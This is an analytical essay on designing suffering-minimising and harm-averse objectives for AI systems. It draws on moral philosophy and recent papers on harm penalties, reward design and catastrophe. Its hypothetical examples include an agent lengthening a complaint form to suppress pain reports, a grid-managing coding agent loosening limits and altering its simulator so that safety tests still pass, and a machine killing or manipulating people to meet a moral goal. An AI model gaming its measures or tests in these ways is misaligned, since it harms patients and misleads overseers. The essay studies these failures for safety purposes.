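Suppose a hospital could hide cameras in its patients' homes to detect falls sooner, sparing them 100 units of pain. If patients discovered the cameras, they would suffer 5,000 units of distress. With a 1% chance of discovery, the expected distress is 50 units, so an agent that minimises expected suffering would install the cameras. With a 3% chance, it is 150 units, so the agent would either not install them or hide them better. Hiding them better reduces expected suffering, but it also makes the violation of patients' privacy harder to correct.

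Braus faces a similar difficulty when he condemns a doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis from an elderly patient to spare her distress. He says the deception does greater harm by diminishing her integrity and dignity, but if she never learns of it, she may not feel this harm. Counting frustrated preferences would cover both cases, because the patient wants the truth and the tenant wants privacy. The agent would still trade those preferences against other people's, so enough prevented falls would justify the cameras, whereas a right to privacy would require the hospital to ask permission.

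### Replies that keep suffering first

A suffering minimiser can answer that respecting rights usually reduces suffering. If doctors took marrow by force, people would avoid hospitals, and their fear and untreated illness would soon cause more than 5 units of suffering. But an agent that reasons this way respects rights only as a means of reducing suffering, and this reason for respecting them no longer applies when nobody will learn what it did.

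Barrington's argument for absolute constraints on AI systems is stronger because it applies even to acts done in secret. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that her machine will mistakenly conclude that it should kill millions of people, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that it will reach this conclusion correctly. If the machine reaches that conclusion, it is 10,000 times more likely to be mistaken than correct. She should therefore forbid the killing in advance, even if she believes that minimising suffering is the right aim. The argument is less persuasive for small violations, because a machine that concludes it should take the marrow may have calculated the total suffering correctly.

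On other suffering-focused views, an agent applies constraints before it minimises suffering, as with the ban on killing. It leaves the woman alone and relieves the patients' pain by other means where it can. If it has no other means, 10 units of suffering remain when 5 were possible. Anyone who thinks the forced operation is wrong should welcome this difference. The agent has a duty to reduce suffering but doesn't minimise it, so the name "suffering minimiser" misdescribes its objective.

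Braus's compassionate principlism tries to combine minimising suffering with respect for individual rights. Principlism is a common approach to medical ethics in which a doctor considers four principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy and justice. Critics complain that it gives no definite answer when these conflict. Braus replaces beneficence with a principle of compassion, which makes it obligatory to reduce unnecessary suffering and merely praiseworthy to increase happiness. A doctor still considers all four principles, but if they conflict, she chooses the action that leads to the least unnecessary suffering.

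He gives two reasons for deciding by compassion. First, breaking any of the other principles also tends to cause suffering, as when an unjust seizure of a farm leaves a family poor and ill. Second, we can use compassion to judge when we may break the others. Enforced quarantine is uncomfortable but justified if it prevents worse suffering from disease, and taxation is justified if it pays for treatment that people can't afford.

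In the marrow case, this procedure leads to taking the woman's marrow, because compassion for the patients takes priority over autonomy and non-maleficence. Her pain counts because it is involuntary, but it comes to 5 units against the patients' 10. Braus could reply that her loss of dignity and her distress at being forced might add more than 5 units. If we stipulate that the 5 units already include these harms, his theory gives the same answer as minimising suffering.

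Braus says the other principles remain useful because they draw attention to suffering that a doctor might overlook. They make a good checklist, but they don't limit what she may do once she has counted everything on it. He also thinks his approach turns moral disputes into factual ones. For instance, doctors can investigate whether a policy of overriding Witness parents would drive whole communities away from modern medicine. But a family that believes it has a right to refuse isn't predicting how much suffering will result, so its dispute with the doctor would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts.

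Compassionate principlism therefore still minimises suffering, except suffering that people have chosen. This exception protects the mountaineer but not the woman with the bone marrow, because she hasn't chosen to suffer.

### Constraints under risk

Almost every action has some chance of violating someone's rights, since even a drive to the supermarket could kill a pedestrian. Constraints against violating rights therefore face the problem Huemer raised for lexical views. A ban on all risk forbids nearly everything, while a fixed limit on risk allows small risks to add up.

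Barrington proposes a more flexible limit. The agent multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability and adds up the results, then rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some number. It chooses the action with the smallest rounded total and uses other values, such as the amount of suffering, to break ties. If killing one person counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1, a 1% risk of killing someone rounds to 0 and a 30% risk stays at 0.3.

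Rounding has two advantages over ignoring small probabilities. A 1% risk of killing a billion people counts as 10 million deaths, so it isn't ignored. And if every option carries a risk of about 30%, the options tie after rounding, so the agent can choose the one that cures billions of headaches even if its risk is a millionth higher, whereas a rule that always takes the smallest risk would give up the cures.

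Splitting an action into parts is still a problem. If an agent performs twenty acts, each with an independent 4% risk of killing someone, each risk rounds to 0, but the chance of killing someone is 56% overall. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The agent then has to remember its past risks, and after enough safe journeys it may have to stop driving, even though the next journey is no more dangerous than the first.

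The proposal also leads to strange advice about information, as Barrington's own example suggests. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing kills her but saves many people. If it is in any other chamber, firing only frightens her.

| What Ronnie knows | What he should do |
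| --- | --- |
| The bullet is in the first chamber | Not fire, because he would certainly kill Amber |
| The bullet is in another chamber | Not fire, because he would frighten her for nothing |
| Only that the first chamber has a 1% chance of holding it | Fire, because the risk rounds to 0 and many lives are at stake |

So Ronnie should fire even though, whatever the facts are, he shouldn't. This violates the sure-thing principle, by which you should do something without knowing a fact if you should do it whether or not the fact holds. Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this, because Ronnie is free of the duty with lives still at stake only when he is uncertain. But if Ronnie could check the chamber, he would have a reason not to, because he would hold fire whatever he found. An agent that protects people's rights shouldn't do better by not finding out whom it is about to kill.

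### Why rules against harm may not make an AI system safe

D'Alessandro examines whether deontology would make a powerful AI system safe. Deontological theories hold that duties and permissions don't depend mainly on how good the consequences are. He calls a system safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, so a system could follow a respectable moral theory and still be unsafe. He focuses on catastrophes such as human extinction.

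His main example is moderate deontology, which holds that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. He argues that it can forbid having children:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain harms her, and causing the pleasure benefits her.
3. An act that harms someone is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
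4. The benefits of a typical life aren't dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So having a child is wrong.

This doesn't require lives to be bad overall. If a life contains 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and "dramatically greater" means ten times as great, creating it is wrong.

An agent-relative constraint wouldn't normally lead a machine to kill people to stop them having children. D'Alessandro describes how it could still become dangerous. The machine might expect people to use it later to help create enormous numbers of new beings, perhaps by settling other planets. If it aims to minimise its own future wrongs, it could kill about 10¹⁰ people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more beings later. Several philosophers defend a duty to commit a smaller violation now to avoid committing larger ones later.

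The machine's goal might instead be for everyone to follow the rules. It could then sterilise people, if its duties allow that, or persuade a few powerful leaders that having children is wrong. Honest persuasion is permissible on almost any view, and it is hard to say exactly where very skilled persuasion becomes manipulation.

Theories that rule out adding up harms have a different weakness, which is that they can leave a large chance of the worse outcome. If an AI system had to choose between everyone's death and half the population's, and decided by tossing a coin weighted by the number of lives, the chance of extinction would still be one in three. With a fair coin, it would be one in two.

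D'Alessandro considers adding safety rules that override the machine's morality, but he expects the problem of risk to return. A rule that forbids every option above some level of danger also needs to rank the forbidden options, so that a machine forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction chooses the thousand deaths. Barrington's rounding handles that case. D'Alessandro adds that safety rules might conflict with the machine's moral duties, if it believes it must discourage births and the rules forbid this.

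His argument shows that a system can be called deontological and still be unsafe, but it doesn't show that side constraints are to blame. Most of the danger comes from giving harm far more weight than benefit, as a suffering minimiser also does, and then applying this weight to births. A constraint against killing blocks the massacre if it covers what the machine does now and doesn't let it kill to reduce its own later violations. A constraint against interfering with people's bodies blocks forced sterilisation. Persuasion is harder to block, since no plausible right protects people from hearing a good argument.

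A theory like Nozick's may avoid part of this trouble. D'Alessandro observes that theories based on self-ownership forbid using people without their consent, and that creating someone who will suffer doesn't obviously use her. Some libertarians nevertheless think that having children exploits them. Strong property rights are also risky, because they can protect a hobbyist who engineers a deadly virus in his garage.

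## Building the objective into an automated decision system

Designers who want an agent to pursue benefits without doing much harm have to base its decisions on both R, a policy's expected total of happiness minus suffering, and H, the policy's expected harm compared with doing nothing. In the four-person example, policy A has R = 21 and H = 5, B has R = 8 and H = 0, C (doing nothing) has R = 2 and H = 0, and D has R = 0 and H = 6.

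The table shows four objectives a designer could write. In the last one, xᵢ is how much person i gains or loses compared with doing nothing.

| Construction | Objective | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm penalty | Maximise R − βH | A if β is below 2.6, B if it is above |
| Harm ceiling | Maximise R while keeping H at or below δ | A if δ is at least 5, otherwise B |
| Harm first | Minimise H, then maximise R among ties | B |
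| Concave function | Maximise the sum of f(xᵢ), where f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x/τ) | A if τ = 10, B if τ = 2 |

### What each construction assumes

Under a harm penalty, enough benefit can outweigh a harm, and β (beta) sets how much benefit is enough. This is the harm aversion of Richens and colleagues, applied to a group.

A ceiling puts no penalty on harm up to a limit and forbids harm beyond it, however large the benefit. Limits on air pollution often work this way. A ceiling isn't a side constraint in Nozick's sense, because a limit of 5 units on total harm lets the agent impose all 5 on one unwilling person.

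Penalties and ceilings can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent could also follow policy F, with R = 11 and H = 2. An agent with a ceiling of 2 chooses F. No penalty leads to F, because A beats F whenever β is below about 3.3 and B beats F whenever β is above 1.5. If the ceiling applies to expected harm, however, the agent can do better than F by following A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise, which also has an expected harm of 2 but an expected R of 13.2. The fourth person then has a 40% chance of losing 5 units. A designer who objects to this has to limit the harm in every possible outcome, as well as the average.

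Minimising harm first gives harm lexical priority over benefit, so the agent prefers B to C only because their harms are exactly equal. If it estimates B's harm at 0.02 and C's at 0.01, it chooses C and does nothing, although B would leave everyone better off. The designer could treat all harms within 0.1 of the lowest as tied, but that again sets a ceiling on harm. The choice of what to minimise first also matters, because an agent that minimised suffering first would choose D.

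Under a concave function, each further unit someone gains adds less to the score, and each further unit they lose subtracts more. A simpler version leaves gains unchanged and multiplies losses by a number k, which gives the same ranking as a harm penalty with β = k − 1.

Under the curved function in the table, one person's gain can never add more than 1 to the score, while a loss of τ (tau) units subtracts exactly 1. No single person's gain can therefore justify a loss of τ to someone else, but several people's gains together can. With τ = 2, the fourth person's loss under A subtracts about 4.7, which three winners could never offset but five could if their gains were large enough.

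This function resembles prioritarianism, but it depends on what people gain or lose rather than on how well off they are, so it protects a rich person's comforts as firmly as a poor person's meals. As with the harm formula, the designer has to apply it to each person before adding up the results. Applying it to the group's total would affect only the agent's attitude to risk.

### A harm penalty in HIV treatment

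Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a harm penalty on medical decisions. They begin with four invented patients who can each have surgery or medication at two successive steps. Operating on everyone at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only at the first step gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate to a quarter.

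Their agent maximises the discounted sum of this utility:

Rₜ(a) = Yₜ(a) − β × HR(Xₜ; a, a′)

Here Yₜ(a) is the outcome of action a at step t, Xₜ is the patient's current condition, and a′ is a reference treatment. HR is the harm rate, the probability that a patient in that condition does worse under a than under a′. With β = 3, the agent accepts a ten-percentage-point increase in the risk of harm in return for a 0.3-unit improvement in outcome.

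The harm rate doesn't measure how much worse off people are. Suppose one treatment leaves half of patients 1 unit worse off, and another leaves a tenth of them 100 units worse off. The penalty is five times as large for the first treatment, although its average loss is 0.5 units and the second's is 10. Y still includes the size of the losses, but gives them no extra weight. The alternative in Li and colleagues' supplement penalises the expected size of the loss, so it better suits anyone who cares most about severe suffering.

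Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments, so Li and colleagues assume a correlation, ρ (rho), between the two outcomes. Suppose a new drug has an average outcome of 6 and the reference drug 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, the new drug's harm rate is 24% if ρ = 0 and 16% if ρ = 0.5, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. The same data are consistent with all these values of ρ, so they recommend trying a range.

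They then subtract the penalty from each outcome in the data and give the adjusted data to a standard learning algorithm. Their main test used monthly records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs to choose from. They describe the data as real-world, but the patients are synthetic. These are the results with ρ = 0:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
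| Treatment as recorded in the data | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 33.9% |
| Learned, no penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Learned, β = 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Learned, β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

Setting β = 3 reduced the outcome by 12% and the harm by 54%. Raising β to 7 reduced the outcome by 16% and the harm by 76%. At other values of ρ, harm fell by at least 51% with β = 3 and at least 71% with β = 7.

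This is a good trade-off if the estimates of harm are right. But the harm rates in the table come from the same kind of estimate that the agent trained on, so they can't be used to check those estimates for errors. Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the learned policy's harm stays close to that of the best policy for the chosen β, but that policy may harm many people if β is low.

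### Moral weights in a rescue robot

Designers can make moral judgements in a formula without calling them that. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulate a rescue vehicle whose user tells it to save a particular victim. On the way, it may come across others. Some of their agents decide whether to turn aside using this utility:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

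With these coefficients, a death is as bad as 100 units of delay, and saving one person exactly offsets losing another. The formula has no term for pain, so an injured person who waits in agony counts the same as one who waits in comfort. It also has no term for the promise to the assigned victim. A designer could subtract 1 for every unit of time a victim spends in severe pain, but this would make 100 such units as bad as a death.

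The utilitarian agent compares its present score with its predicted score at the moment it picks up the extra victim. If she is five steps away and there are no hazards, the score rises by 50 − 5 = 45, so the agent makes the detour. Because the prediction ends at the pickup, it leaves out the −100 for a death, even if the assigned victim later dies because of the detour.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five agents on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims, five hazard zones and a deadline of 45 time units for reaching each victim. Entering a hazard zone breaks a rule, and in one of the two sets of runs it also takes extra time. The table shows the results from the set without the extra time.

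| Agent | Rescues others on the way? | Avoids hazards? | Assigned victim saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.54 people per map, while the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 1.36, so keeping the promise led to more rescues. This is evidence against looking only one pickup ahead, but not against utilitarianism, because a utilitarian who predicted the whole mission would have counted the later death.

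When hazards caused delays, the amoral agent's short cuts made it late, so it saved the assigned victim in fewer runs (72.6%) than the deontic agent did (81.3%). Obeying the rule is also faster in that version of the simulation, so the result can't show whether an agent should follow the rule when doing so leads to deaths.

Earlier systems often kept moral rules separate from planning. The Ethical Governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues introduced in 2009, was a filter that blocked a machine's actions if they broke prescribed rules. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues instead let moral considerations change the plan while the agent carries it out.

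### When the agent lowers the measurement

No sensor measures suffering directly, whereas a rescue robot can count the people it has saved. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest starting from a basic aim, such as minimising a passenger's discomfort, and choosing measurable proxies for it, such as a satisfaction score. The designer then selects an inexpensive set of proxies and sets their weights by asking someone to choose between hypothetical outcomes.

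Suppose the designer of a clinic's decision system thinks an hour of severe pain is as bad as somewhere between 0 and 16 missed check-ups. She asks a doctor whether one such hour is worse than 8 missed check-ups. If the doctor says yes, she asks about 12, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so four answers narrow it to one check-up. But the procedure assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, so it can't show that someone gives severe pain lexical priority. A doctor who thinks no number of missed check-ups could be as bad will answer yes every time, and the weight will end up at the top of the range.

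Even with the right weight, the agent may lower the measured pain without reducing the actual pain. Suppose 100 patients are in pain and 60 of them report it. The agent loses β points per report and can treat 20 patients, make the complaint form longer, or do both. The longer form cuts the share of patients in pain who report it from 60% to 20%.

| Action | Cost in other benefits | Patients in pain | Reports of pain |
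| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Treat 20 patients | 30 | 80 | 48 |
| Lengthen the form | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Both | 40 | 80 | 16 |

Lengthening the form is worthwhile for the agent when β is above 0.25. If the agent couldn't change the form, treating the patients would be worthwhile when β is above 2.5. With the longer form, treatment removes only 4 reports instead of 12, so it isn't worthwhile until β is above 7.5. At β = 5, the agent therefore lengthens the form and leaves 20 people in pain whom it would otherwise have treated. A designer who responds to the patients' suffering by raising the penalty from 1 to 5 gives the agent more reason to suppress their reports, but not enough to treat them.

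Shi and Knox recommend using several proxies, so that the agent can't improve all of them at once without doing roughly what the designer wants. The clinic could add nurses' observations, sleep and requests for painkillers to the patients' own reports. This makes the proxies harder to exploit, though sedating every patient might improve all four measures.

Another part of their method has the opposite effect, because it saves money by dropping measurements that seem redundant. If the dose of a painkiller is the only thing that affects pain, and pain is the only thing that affects reports, then there is no need to measure pain or reports separately. This is safe only if those assumptions about causes are correct. If the drug fails in some patients, an agent rewarded for doses will keep giving it to them, and the reports that would have exposed the failure no longer count.

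### Is a cost objective safer than a reward objective?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that bad proxies become more dangerous as agents become more capable. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, whereas a very capable robot maximising an arbitrary score might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

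They call a policy catastrophic if its results, judged by the designer's true preferences, fall below a safety threshold. The threshold is at most what an agent with no knowledge of its environment or the designer's wishes could achieve. Under certain conditions, they prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if its score contains at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

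information ≥ D / p

Here p is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an unrelated score would achieve. If the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated score achieves 0.01, including an allowance for variation, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

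That is far too much to write by hand, but not obviously too much to learn from data. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures by assuming that one safe outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the agent needs millions or billions of alternatives in case some are unattainable. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether those guesses are roughly right.

Minimising a score instead of maximising one doesn't by itself avoid the theorem. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is scored on keeping the number of outages low and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

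Costs can't fall below zero, while rewards can keep growing, but this limit doesn't ensure that an agent will minimise suffering in an acceptable way. The agent can reach zero recorded suffering with an empty ward, unconscious patients or broken sensors.

Minimising counterfactual harm, meaning harm compared with doing nothing, is more promising. The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the score before the agent learns about its environment, and that the score depends only on what happens. Counterfactual harm also depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. But an agent that only minimises this harm has no reason to act, so the designer must also reward it for something. The agent then has a reason to look for harms that increase its reward and that the measure misses.

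The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells you nothing about how good any other is. This assumption fits suffering poorly, since someone who knows that a burnt hand hurts can guess that a burnt foot does too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that learning about one group tells you nothing about another. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about fixed scores than as an estimate of how hard it is to describe suffering.

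They suggest two remedies. Designers can limit how strongly the agent optimises, for example by keeping it close to a policy they already trust. In a simplified setting, they prove that some degree of restraint lets even a crude score improve on an agent with no knowledge, though the proof doesn't give a way to find that degree. Designers can also let people correct the score while the agent is working. In the clinic, patients could then object to the longer form, provided the agent didn't control how they did so.

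### Telling a model to care about suffering

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, name suffering directly instead of hoping that a proxy will capture it. They want to build four ideas from Buddhist traditions into AI systems:

- **Mindfulness:** the system monitors its own reasoning and goals.
- **Emptiness:** it treats every goal and belief as provisional.
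- **Non-duality:** it doesn't draw a strict boundary between itself and others.
- **Boundless care:** it cares about all beings without favouring any of them.

One proposal is to design future systems to keep what they observe close to what they predict. The designer would make other beings' distress count as a large error, so the system would act to reduce it. But this may bring back the problem of proxies, since a system could also reduce this error by observing fewer of the beings in distress.

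They tested a much simpler version by adding instructions to requests sent to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The test used 100 prompts from AILuminate, a collection of requests designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4o then scored its own answers from 0 to 100.

| Instructions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflect on one's own biases and beliefs | 68.9 |
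| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four ideas | 74.7 |

Every improvement except the one for emptiness was statistically significant. The boundless care instructions, which make relieving suffering the "foundational criterion" for interpreting rules, raised the score by 12.2 points.

These results don't show that the concern for suffering caused the improvement. The same instructions also included non-duality, the idea that self and other aren't ultimately separate, which scored almost as well on its own. No test compared the instructions with neutral ones of similar length, so any request to think carefully might have helped.

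The scoring also favours a certain style, since wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance make up 40% of the score and harmfulness only 20%. A rise of about 31 points on those three measures would account for the whole 12.2 points, even if the answers were no less harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks for help cheating in a test. The model simply refuses when it has no added instructions, while with boundless care it also acknowledges the student's stress and suggests ways to study in the time left. The second answer is better, but we learn little from it about how the model would weigh one person's suffering against another's happiness.

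A fairer test would compare instructions of equal length that differ only in whether they mention suffering, happiness or general care. The people scoring the answers wouldn't know which instructions the model had received. Some questions would force a choice like the one between policies A and B.

The student's case also illustrates the more general objection that avoiding harm isn't enough. A system that refuses every request does little harm, but it also does little good. Laukkonen and colleagues partly agree, since they define boundless care as concern for the "flourishing of all beings", but their instructions mention suffering and not flourishing. An assistant that only relieves suffering has no reason to help a contented person learn the piano, except perhaps to spare her the frustration of learning alone. A designer who wants it to help has to value something besides the absence of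 suffering, and must then decide how much weight to give that value relative to suffering.

If non-duality leads an agent to treat everyone's suffering as its own, the agent may reason about the woman with the bone marrow as a person reasons about going to the dentist, accepting some pain to prevent more. Nozick rejected this reasoning. Emptiness could keep the agent from applying it too rigidly, but might also weaken the agent's concern for suffering by making it less attached to all its goals.

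### Checks for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a suffering-minimising or harm-averse objective can begin with these checks:

1. **Turn the coefficients into trades.** Work out how many hours of agony the objective treats as equal to a death, and how many pleasant afternoons as equal to an hour of agony. The designer should be willing to defend those numbers to the people affected.
2. **Score the policies nobody wants.** Include permanent sedation, painless killing and preventing all births, even if the agent can't yet do any of them. If one comes out on top, a small gain in capability could make it a real option.
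3. **Try to cheat.** Ask people who didn't design the objective to improve its score without helping anyone, and see how cheaply they can do it.
4. **Keep one measure out of the agent's reach.** For example, independent staff could interview a random sample of patients. If recorded suffering falls but the interviews don't improve, suspend the system.
5. **Change the assumptions that data can't settle.** Recalculate the agent's choices with another baseline, and with other guesses about how the same person would have fared under a different action.
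6. **Find out who can stop it.** Those acted upon, or someone who speaks for them, need a way to object that doesn't pass through the agent.
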